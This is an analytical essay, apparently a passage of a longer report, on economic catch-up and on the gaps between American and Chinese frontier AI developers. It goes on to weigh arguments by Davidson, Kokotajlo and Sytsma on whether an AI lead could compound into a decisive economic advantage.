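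Most of the catching up took place in the quarter-century after the Second World War. Abramovitz attributes this to several conditions that happened to coincide. The technological gap was unusually wide, and Europe and Japan had educated workers and experience of large-scale industry. Trade was opening up, and millions of farm workers could move to better jobs. War and defeat had also weakened cartels and other groups that might have resisted change. Earlier followers lacked some of these conditions. After the First World War, for example, Europe raised trade barriers and suffered repeated financial crises.

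### Incomes in the rest of the world

Incomes in the world as a whole diverged over two centuries. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes compare the richest group of countries with Africa, which was the poorest in both 1820 and 1998. The ratio of their incomes per person rose from 3 to 19 between those years. Africa's income per person grew by 60% between 1950 and 1998, but income per person in the richest countries grew faster.

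Economists who tested for convergence in the 1990s found little sign that poor countries had been gaining on rich ones since 1960. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, repeated the tests with 25 more years of data and found a trend towards convergence since 1990 and actual convergence since 2000. Growth had sped up in poor countries and slowed at the frontier. But the gap was closing by less than 1% a year, and even at 1% it would take about 70 years to halve.

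This finding concerns unconditional convergence, meaning that poorer countries grow faster on average whatever their policies. Older studies had found only conditional convergence, in which poor countries gain on rich ones with similar policies, institutions and levels of education. According to Kremer and colleagues, the relationship between growth and many of these characteristics had weakened, while the effects of investment, education and population growth had stayed about the same.

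In *Comment on "Converging to Convergence"*, Acemoglu and Molina (2021) reanalysed the data and found no major change in the patterns of convergence. They also found that the relationship between institutions and growth had not weakened, and the estimated benefit of democracy was, if anything, slightly larger than before. They mainly dispute the explanation that institutions now matter less for growth. The finding that poor countries have grown faster on average since 2000 doesn't depend on that explanation, but the faster growth could easily end if institutions matter as much as they used to.

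Another comment, *Growing Pains?*, points out that inequality within countries rose during the same period, so a country's average income can catch up while its poorest people gain little. The catch-up between countries has also been too recent and too slow to change the distribution of income between them much. Acemoglu and colleagues describe that distribution as largely stable since the 1950s, with a small increase in its spread.

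The World Bank reported in 2024 that in about half of the 75 poorest countries, income per person had grown more slowly since 2020 than in rich countries. Those years include the pandemic and a sharp rise in food and energy prices, so this may not be a lasting change.

### The spread of single technologies

Income depends on much besides technology, so data on technology use are a more direct test of copying. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. It measures how much each country used a technology, for instance by tractors per person or the share of steel made by a particular process.

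Countries converged in 91% of the technologies. On average the gaps closed by 3.7% a year, enough to halve them in 19 years. Technologies invented after 1925 converged almost three times as fast as older ones. Americans had about 1,100 times as many mobile phones per person as the Chinese in 1990, but only seven times as many in 2000. Some delays were very long. France took 45 years to reach the number of telephones per person that America had in 1910, and India took 90.

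The 91% overstates how evenly these technologies spread around the world, because many of the series cover only rich countries, including nearly all of those for the 49 medical technologies, such as scanners and transplants. But gaps closed faster when poor countries were included. Among 55 technologies with data for both rich and poor countries, gaps closed by 2.9% a year worldwide and by 1.9% a year among rich countries alone.

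A follower can be catching up in every existing technology and still not gain on the leader overall, because new technologies keep arriving and the same countries tend to lead in most of them. If the follower starts equally far behind each time and closes each gap at the same speed, its overall distance from the leader never changes. Comin and colleagues conclude that followers have gained overall, because they have closed the gaps faster in newer technologies. If new technologies stopped arriving, followers could close the remaining gaps without speeding up.

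Comin and Mestieri's later study of how technologies spread is less encouraging. New technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner and sooner after rich ones, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence during the twentieth.

The two studies can both be right because they compare different things. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito follow each technology over time and find that countries' use of it usually becomes more similar as it spreads. Comin and Mestieri compare older technologies with newer ones and find that the gap in use between rich and poor countries ends up wider for the newer ones. A poor country may get mobile phones within a few years of their invention and still have far fewer per person than a rich one decades later.

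### Leaders that never reached a ceiling

None of these leaders stopped growing because it had run out of improvements to make. Britain was still advancing when the United States overtook it, and American productivity has kept rising since. The record therefore shows how followers do while the leader is still advancing. The Nelson–Phelps prediction that the gap closes completely when the leader stops has never been tested directly for a whole economy.

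*Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2017) makes a similar prediction for companies. In its model, innovation widens the productivity gaps between companies because the best ones pull ahead, while adoption narrows those gaps. If innovation stopped and adoption continued, every company would end up at the frontier. Even companies that make nearly identical products differ widely in productivity, but new ideas keep arriving in those industries too, so the prediction remains untested.

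Periods when a leader slowed down are the nearest substitute, and they give mixed results. American productivity growth fell after 1973. If c is 5%, a leader that slows from 2% to 1% should let a follower rise from 71% to 83% of its level, covering half that distance in about 12 years. But the other industrial countries slowed down too. In Abramovitz's figures, the correlation between a country's starting productivity and its later growth was −0.90 between 1960 and 1973, which indicates strong catching up, and only −0.13 between 1973 and 1979. A common explanation is that the followers had already used up most of the backlog. The later period is also short and includes two oil crises. The period since 2000 fits the model better, since the frontier grew more slowly and poor countries gained ground. But their own growth also sped up, so the frontier's slowdown can't explain all of the gain.

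Some technologies have levelled off, giving followers time to catch up. China's C919 airliner, which carried its first paying passengers in 2023, cruises at roughly the same speed as its newest Western rivals and the Boeing 707 of 1958, so China had caught up in cruising speed after 65 years. But engine efficiency is still improving, and the C919 uses engines from a joint venture of American and French companies.

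## How far apart the developers of frontier AI are

Followers catch up far faster in AI than in airliner manufacturing, usually matching a leader's model within a year. The leading AI companies are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and, on some measures, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their closest foreign rivals are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. The Chinese companies mostly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The American leaders keep their best models closed and sell access to them over the internet.

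### The gaps in 2026

On the Arena website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The scores work like chess ratings. A model that is d points ahead should win this share of the votes:

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Anthropic led in March with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. Anthropic's best model would win only about 53% of votes against OpenAI's, 56% against the best Chinese model, which was 39 points behind Anthropic's, and 57% against the best open-weight model, which was 49 points behind. A year earlier, the gap between the first and fourth models was 97 points, enough for the first to win 64% of votes against the fourth.

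Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), adjusting for each test's difficulty. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In data Epoch AI (2026) published in May, OpenAI's best public model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the four-point gap between OpenAI and Meta equals about three and a half months of progress.

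*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on the same index. The gap had averaged four months, or eight points, since January. At the average pace, the top score takes seven months to rise eight points, but a lag measured between releases can differ from this trend by several months because new models raise the top score in jumps. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The two gaps are related because most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

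In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute measures how well models carry out cyberattacks. In July, the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap has since "broadly held", according to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.

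| Gap | Measure | Time lag | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four American companies | Arena, March 2026 | Not given | 22 points |
| Top four American companies | ECI, May 2026 | 3.5 months at the trend rate | 4 points |
| Closed and open-weight models | Arena, March 2026 | Not given | 49 points |
| Closed and open-weight models | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points |
| Closed and open-weight models | British cyber tests, late 2026 | 4 months | Not given |
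| American and Chinese models | Arena, March 2026 | Not given | 39 points |
| American and Chinese models | ECI | 7 months on average since 2023 | 8 points in May 2026 |
| American and Chinese models | US government tests, April 2026 | 8 months | 460 points |

The three scales are different, so the points in one row can't be compared with those in another unless the measure is the same.

### Why the measures disagree

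The Stanford report expresses the 39-point Arena gap between American and Chinese models as 2.7% and concludes that the difference "has effectively closed". The percentage is arbitrary because predicted votes depend only on the differences between Arena scores. Subtracting 1,000 points from every model's score would leave those predictions unchanged but turn the 2.7% into 8.4%.

*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind US models in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the gap was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Percentage gaps on ordinary tests shrink as models approach full marks, so the figure can fall even if the difference in ability stays the same.

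CAISI's results show how large this effect can be. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were about 14 times as high. With that lead, if DeepSeek's model solves 50% of the tasks on a hard test, GPT-5.5 should solve 93%, a gap of 43 percentage points. If DeepSeek's model solves 97% on an easy test, GPT-5.5 should solve 99.8%, a gap of about three points. In the actual results, both models scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%.

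Developers can also choose tests that suit their models. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI estimated eight. CAISI is part of the government of the US, one of the rivals, and outsiders can't check its private tests. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months.

Estimates of lag can vary widely even for a single model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published. None of the 35 covered cyberattacks, biology or very long documents. scaling01 estimates Kimi K3's lag at about a month and a half on an index weighted towards office work and short programming tasks, but at about five months on the ECI.

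Kimi K3 was further behind on cyberattacks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. It never ran its own code on the target in 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, whereas the best American models succeeded about 20 times.

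The five-month figure measures how long ago the leaders had models as capable as Kimi K3 is now. scaling01 also estimated that Chinese models would need 8 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. This estimate is longer because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance that Chinese companies had yet to make. They may have needed less time to match it on cyberattacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out six months after Mythos Preview, and if Claude Mythos 5 is at least as good at these as Mythos Preview, Moonshot had caught up by then.

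How far apart developers appear at any moment also depends on who released a model last. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 55 on an index of ten tests (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). When it came out in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, with 58, and three of the leading American models had 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Six weeks later, it was 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*), probably because American companies had released newer ones.

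Nearly all these comparisons use released models, although companies have better ones in-house. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February. Claude Fable 5, the first model of similar ability available to the general public, came out on 9 June. For those three and a half months, a comparison of public models understated Anthropic's lead. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but scaling01 believes they do less safety testing before release, which would make their delays shorter.

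The gap in ability that a lag in months represents also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. By the lag rule, a follower seven months behind has about half the leader's time horizon if horizons double every 196 days, METR's long-run estimate, and about a fifth if they double every 89 days, the rate METR has measured since 2024.

### What helps followers catch up

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of fast copying. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and the full o1 followed in December. OpenAI didn't publish its training method and hid most of the models' reasoning from users, but DeepSeek certainly learned from OpenAI at least that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by February it was within five points of o1 on the Arena.

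R1 was further behind on the ECI, where it scored 139, compared with 137 for o1-mini and 143 for o1. The improved R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 still fell just short of o1, but Alibaba's Qwen3 was clearly ahead of o1 by July. It took about four months to copy o1's main idea and about seven to match the full product.

DeepSeek published both R1's weights and its training method, so other companies could copy it. By April 2026 the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within two ECI points of each other. Because its weights are open, anyone with enough chips can now start from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* and be only months behind the frontier without training a model. Open weights mainly help followers catch up with each other, since the leaders keep their weights private.

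Followers can also learn from a closed model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. When DeepSeek released R1, it compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. After reinforcement learning, a smaller model solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 73% when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. DeepSeek had full access to R1, whereas a rival distilling a closed model has to collect answers through a public service that may hide the reasoning and block suspicious accounts.

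*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. Analysts quoted in the article attribute the narrowing gap to the companies' efficiency as well as to distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced distillation attempts to Chinese developers. None of this shows how many months distillation saves these developers.

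The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse on cyberattacks than on other tasks. American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so a rival can't easily collect good answers to train on. But three months later Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a four-month-old American model on attacks too, so either the safeguards let enough answers through or Moonshot didn't need them.

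When researchers change employers, they take unpublished knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later its models led the Arena. After its Arena scores stopped rising in early 2025, Meta hired dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. In April 2026 it released a model within three ECI points of the best one then on public sale. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so hiring doesn't explain all of the improvement. Hiring probably explains the closeness among American companies better than it explains China's progress, because far fewer people move from the leading American companies to Chinese ones.

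A rival that stole a model's weights could close the gap overnight, but it would get only that model, not the ability to build the next one. None of the measured gaps suggests that such a theft has happened, although a successful one might stay secret.

### What keeps followers behind

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese companies train with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about 11 times as many, 6.6 × 10^25, to train GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 was released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148 on the ECI, two points below GPT-5. If the estimates are right, better methods made up for most of the difference in computing power. Moonshot developed some of those methods itself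 and could copy others.

A company short of chips has less computing power for experiments and for serving users, as well as for the final training run. scaling01 points out that two countries with equally good models would still be unequal if one could run far more copies of them, and run them faster. The test scores compare single models, so they leave out this part of the American lead.

Developers have become more secretive, which slows copying. Stanford's AI Index reports that the most capable models are among the least transparent. Epoch AI can estimate the computing power behind Kimi K2.5 but gives no figure for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. Still, secrecy about o1's training method held DeepSeek back by only a few months. Developers can protect a model better by not releasing it at all, because rivals then can't query it or train on its answers.

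Leaders can also use their best models for their own research before anyone else can use them. AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by itself, and the company's progress has sped up. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's ECI scores were rising by 18 points a year, or 25 if Mythos Preview is included, compared with 14 for Moonshot and 16 for Z.ai. This difference would fit with AI's research work helping the leader more than the followers, but extra chips could also produce it. Each company's trend is also based on only a few models.

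### Whether a slowing frontier explains the narrowing

Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) interprets the Stanford figures as a sign that AI has entered a phase of "diminishing technological returns". If that is right, the narrowing gap between US and Chinese models would support the saturation argument.

If rivals were converging because progress was levelling off, the leaders' progress should be slowing, and it isn't. The ECI frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at more than twice the pace of models that don't reason step by step. That is not a slowdown, because on any given test each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of solving a task by the same factor. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. The Stanford report itself describes models improving faster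 than researchers can write harder tests. Models have reached the ceiling of individual tests, which brings their scores on those tests together even though the models are still improving.

The time lags support the same conclusion. If two rivals followed the same curve towards a ceiling, the lag between them would stay constant while the difference in ability shrank. On cyber tasks, the lag itself fell from 6–10 months to about 4–7 months while the frontier was moving quickly. Followers must have sped up, through copying, their own research or both. But a shorter lag doesn't prove that followers are closer to the leader in ability. In the Nelson–Phelps model of copying, faster progress by the leader shortens the follower's lag but also raises the ratio of the leader's technology level to the follower's.

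It is also unclear how much the gaps have narrowed. The American lead over China on the Arena grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 7 points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026. The four-month gap that Edwards and Emberson found is slightly larger than the three-month gap Epoch AI found in October 2025. The narrowing is clearest since 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead of everyone else, and the frontier advanced rapidly over that period.

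Copying therefore explains the pattern better than saturation does, although nobody has separated its effect from that of the followers' own research. New restrictions may help to separate them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, only two months more than their average lag since 2023. If the lag stays near four months after American companies cut off most distillation, Chinese developers' own research must contribute more than their accusers think.

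## How a lead can widen before growth slows

The closest followers in AI are only months behind. If one economy were seven months behind another and both grew at 2% a year, the follower would be about 1% poorer. If both tripled in size every year, the follower would have only about half the leader's income. Several researchers have therefore asked whether AI could speed up growth enough for one country or company to pull away from everyone else before growth slows.

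### From output to workers to more output

Davidson's Forethought essay sets out the main economic argument. A growing economy can build more machines but can't build more people, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output. If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, an economy could build workers too. Doubling the machines and workers would double output, which could then be used to double them again. That alone would produce exponential growth. A larger economy would also do more research, and better technology would let each generation of robots build the next one sooner, so the growth rate would rise. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

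Suppose one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year. The larger country is then about 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up and the smaller country follows the same path 14 years behind, the gap widens. Once both economies double every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and produces more than 99% of their combined output. Davidson thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks.

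How far the lead widens also depends on how much room there is to grow. Under the hyperbolic equation that Davidson uses for isolated economies,

lead ratio = 1 + initial lead × leader's growth factor

where the initial lead is a fraction (0.1 if the leader starts 10% ahead) and the growth factor is the number of times the leader's output has multiplied. A leader that starts 10% ahead and grows tenfold is then twice as large as the follower, and one that grows 100-fold is 11 times as large.

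### Trade and the need for a majority

Countries that trade with each other grow partly as a single economy, so Davidson measures size by trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. Suppose it refused to trade while the other 75% of the world economy formed a bloc that began growing at 3% a year. Under the hyperbolic equation, the United States would begin growing at 1% a year, and after 30 years its share of world output would be below 5%.

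Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. With a majority, it could refuse to trade and still pull ahead, which would let it insist on favourable terms. A century of trade hasn't given the United States a majority, and it probably couldn't gain one by bargaining from its 25% share, because it would lose more than its partners if talks failed.

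A lead in AI might let one country produce more than half of the world's output. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output became eight times as large relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73% of the total. But part of Britain's rise came before the Industrial Revolution. In Maddison's figures, its share only tripled between 1700 and 1870, and a similar gain would leave the United States with about half.

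The other route to dominance is an alliance. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output. The formula gives the amount such a bloc would have to grow to turn its majority into dominance.

| Bloc's starting share | Growth needed to reach 90% | Growth needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 396-fold | 4,851-fold |
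| 60% | 16-fold | 196-fold |
| 73% | 5-fold | 59-fold |

A bare majority is therefore worth little if growth slows early. If the allies' growth stopped after a hundredfold increase, they would have about 75% of world output, and the rest of the world would then start to catch up. A 396-fold increase might also run into physical limits. At 250 times today's energy use, waste heat alone would warm the Earth by 3°C, although output can grow faster than energy use. A country that already had 73% would need far less growth.

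### The cost of doing without other countries

No country makes everything it needs. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if America were cut off from trade, it would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson replies that the loss could be temporary. Suppose ending trade cut both sides' output to a third. The leader would keep its majority, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

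This reply assumes that both sides lose the same share of output. If a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it while the others lost half, the two sides would be level. A country that led in AI software but depended on foreign chips and machinery might well lose a larger share than its rivals. How long the damage lasted would depend partly on how quickly AI could replace the missing suppliers, which Davidson doesn't estimate.

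### Why copying is the strongest objection

Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. A leader has to make each discovery itself, while followers can buy its products, take them apart and study them. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to guard secrets and also stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad, because the buyer's country learns something about the technology from each sale. The companies have no reason to count that learning against the sale.

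AI might even encourage companies to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are outside the United States, and AI that supplies abundant mental work is most valuable when combined with them. Davidson expects, for instance, that American AI systems will direct workers in German factories to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots, also in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

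A government could forbid such deals, but this would make its country poorer in the short run, and its AI companies might lose customers to Chinese ones. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might accept these losses, and so might an alliance of democracies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. American controls on chip exports are already a step toward the kind of restrictions such an alliance might adopt.

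### The danger of setting a precedent

Members of a winning bloc might fear that some of them would be outgrown next. In Davidson's example, 100 people each control 1% of output, and 51 of them join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc.

Davidson answers that members might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make promises they couldn't break. Davidson finds two replies most convincing, that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. Those replies work better for a country than for today's alliance. The allies produce 50.5% of world output, so they would lose their majority if Australia alone left.

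Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying. Davidson is unsure whether any country would make that effort, or whether it would succeed.

A single company would find coordination easier but would start with far less capital. Davidson imagines a company that has the only advanced AI for nine months and begins with $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in those nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. If its capital doubled in a year, the rate Davidson had estimated for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would have only $1.7 trillion by the end. Davidson later judged faster doubling more plausible, since AI would have improved a great deal by the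 time the company's software lead ran out, but still considered it unlikely that the company would overtake the rest of the world.

### Whether copying would speed up too

In a discussion of the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo argues that copying would be far too slow to matter. If AI made one country's progress 100 times as fast, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems would replace the people who now know the secrets and might leak them.

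Davidson replies that followers would have AI too. Copying starts with more clues than inventing, so there is no obvious reason for AI to speed up copying less. Kokotajlo accepts this for followers whose AI is about as good as the leader's, but not for followers that are six months behind during an extremely fast period of progress. Davidson estimates that a six-month lag could then mean a gap of about six orders of magnitude in effective compute, and concedes that copying with the weaker AI might be too slow.

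In the Nelson–Phelps model of copying, how far followers end up behind the leader depends on how fast they copy relative to how fast the leader grows. If the leader grows 2% a year and followers close 5% of the gap each year, they end up at about 71% of the leader's level. If the leader's growth rises a hundredfold, to 200% a year, and copying doesn't speed up, they end up at about 2%. If copying becomes ten times as fast, they end up at 20%, and if it becomes 100 times as fast, they stay at 71%.

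The two also disagree about what would happen once software stopped improving. Davidson expects followers to have equally good AI soon afterwards. They could then catch up if factories and robots still had years of growth ahead. Kokotajlo expects the two kinds of growth to overlap, so that the leader would already control most of the world's useful productive capacity when its rivals' software caught up. Davidson agrees that a leader could outgrow everyone if it had more than half of the world's physical capital within six months of the end of rapid software progress. To reach that share in six months, a country that started with a quarter of the world's capital would have to double its own about every four months while everyone else's stood still. Neither has evidence that robots could multiply that fast. A plateau in software would help followers only if industry grew more slowly than Kokotajlo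 expects.

Whitfill raises a different problem for the leader. Suppose OpenAI uses each of its models to build the next, up to GPT-8, and sells access to GPT-8. A rival could then use it to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop any of the models before GPT-9. The leader could ban customers from using its model this way, but Whitfill asks how it would enforce the ban. It could also keep its best model to itself, as Anthropic did for a few months with Mythos Preview, but would then give up the income from selling it.

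### Kokotajlo's argument about hoarded ideas

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a leader could win by keeping its discoveries secret, partly in reply to the objection that one project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He put the chance that some AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even if progress were continuous and many projects took part.

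Suppose the world publishes 900 new ideas a year, which everyone can use. The leading project makes another 100 discoveries a year and keeps them secret, while its closest rival makes 90 and also keeps them secret. The leader does only a small part of the world's research, but its lead over the rival still grows by ten ideas a year. If having more ideas also makes a project better at finding new ones, the lead grows faster.

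Kokotajlo expected a leader to keep its secrets well enough to widen its lead, because leaks and spying would still happen at roughly the usual human pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but did not build its own atomic bomb until four years after the United States. A leader also might not have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit by 2019, and its parent company covered losses of about a billion dollars a year.

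Kokotajlo later found a flaw in treating a stock of secret ideas as a fixed number of years. In the same example, a hoard of 1,000 ideas puts the leader about a year ahead of a rival that gains 990 a year. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 9,900 a year and catches up in 37 days. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one was in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo also allows that the number of hoarded ideas might measure military advantage better than the number of years does, in which case the shrinking time lag would matter less.

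The original scenario also contains an arithmetic error. It ends with a six-month lead, which Kokotajlo equates with 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to match the 30-year lead that Kokotajlo considers decisive, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast.

In the revised argument, the outcome depends on how much of the relevant research the leader does itself. Kokotajlo guesses that 30% would probably be enough for a company at the start of several years of fast progress. Today's leading AI companies publish less than they used to, which makes hoarding ideas more realistic than it was in 2019. But several of them are nearly level, and each would have to keep its ideas from the others as well as from foreign rivals. Christiano, who doubted that a small group could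 pull ahead, agreed that a major world power might.

### A model of three gaps

Sytsma's RAND report expresses these feedback arguments as equations. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that feeds its own growth until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this doesn't imply that the leader could dominate anyone by force.

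The simplest version of the model has only two gaps between the rival blocs, in the quality of their AI technology (x) and in how widely they use it (z). The full model adds a third (h), in hardware such as chips and data centres. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the lead ratio, so zero means equality and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. In simplified notation, the gaps change as follows:

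dx/dt = a·x + p × (the smaller of z and h)

dz/dt = b·z + q·x − s × (z − h, if z is larger than h)

dh/dt = d·h + m·y

The terms a, b and d describe how each gap affects its own growth. If a is negative, the technology gap tends to shrink as the follower copies or catches up. If a is positive, a wider gap grows faster, which would happen if better AI helped the leader improve its AI faster.

The other terms link the gaps to one another. Wider use yields experience that improves the technology (p), and better technology encourages wider use (q). If the leader's use of AI outgrows its hardware, the shortage holds it back (s). The leader's higher income (y) pays for more hardware (m). At the start, the leader also gets an advantage in all three areas that lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades.

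With plentiful hardware, the gaps close only if both of these conditions hold:

a + b < 0 and a·b > p·q

In the simulations, b is always negative. If the technology gap reinforces itself, a is positive, so a·b is negative, the second condition fails, and the result is always divergence. If a is negative, the lead can still grow through p and q, a process Sytsma calls a development flywheel.

When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly to income, the main condition becomes a·(d + m) > p·m. Suppose the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink by 15% a year and m is 0.05. The lead then grows if p is above 0.3. A shortage of chips holds the leader back at first, but later protects its lead, because the leader can afford more new chips than the follower and using them improves its technology.

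### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, 500 for each combination of four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment, with the other values drawn at random from wide ranges. Across the combinations, the gaps were closing in 20% to 24% of runs, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62%.

| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
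|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The remaining runs, about 28% of the total, were diverging more slowly. Their leaders were on average only 30% richer after 20 years, so a growing lead is not necessarily large. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often gaps closed, because that depends on the feedback terms.

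Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a self-reinforcing technology gap. Another 80 reached a hundredfold gap because income paid for hardware, and two did so through the development flywheel. In a shorter account of the results, Sytsma gives a median time of about 10 years for the first group and 14.5 years for the others.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. The stronger of two policies was meant to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware. At its maximum strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of runs with it. The 12% figure depends on the maximum strength Sytsma chose. At that strength, the policy subtracts 0.06 from a, which averages 0.25 when positive, so a usually stays positive and the technology gap continues to reinforce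 itself.

### How much the assumptions decide

The simulations drew the parameter *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in 62.5% of draws. Every positive value leads to divergence, so this assumption determines the direction of most runs in advance.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value of a, and 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so did. The overall figure of 51% therefore depends mostly on how often a was positive. If a had only a 10% chance of being positive, and nothing else changed, the figure would fall to about 13%. Sytsma found that lowering the threshold to fiftyfold hardly changes the results, but that doesn't test the range for a.

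The upper limit of 0.5 is also weakly supported. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make the leader's software improve four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress is unavailable to the follower. Together, these assumptions imply that the leader's technology outgrows the follower's by about 0.5 a year in logarithms. That would add a constant amount to the gap each year, but in the model *a* multiplies the gap, so the gap grows faster and faster.

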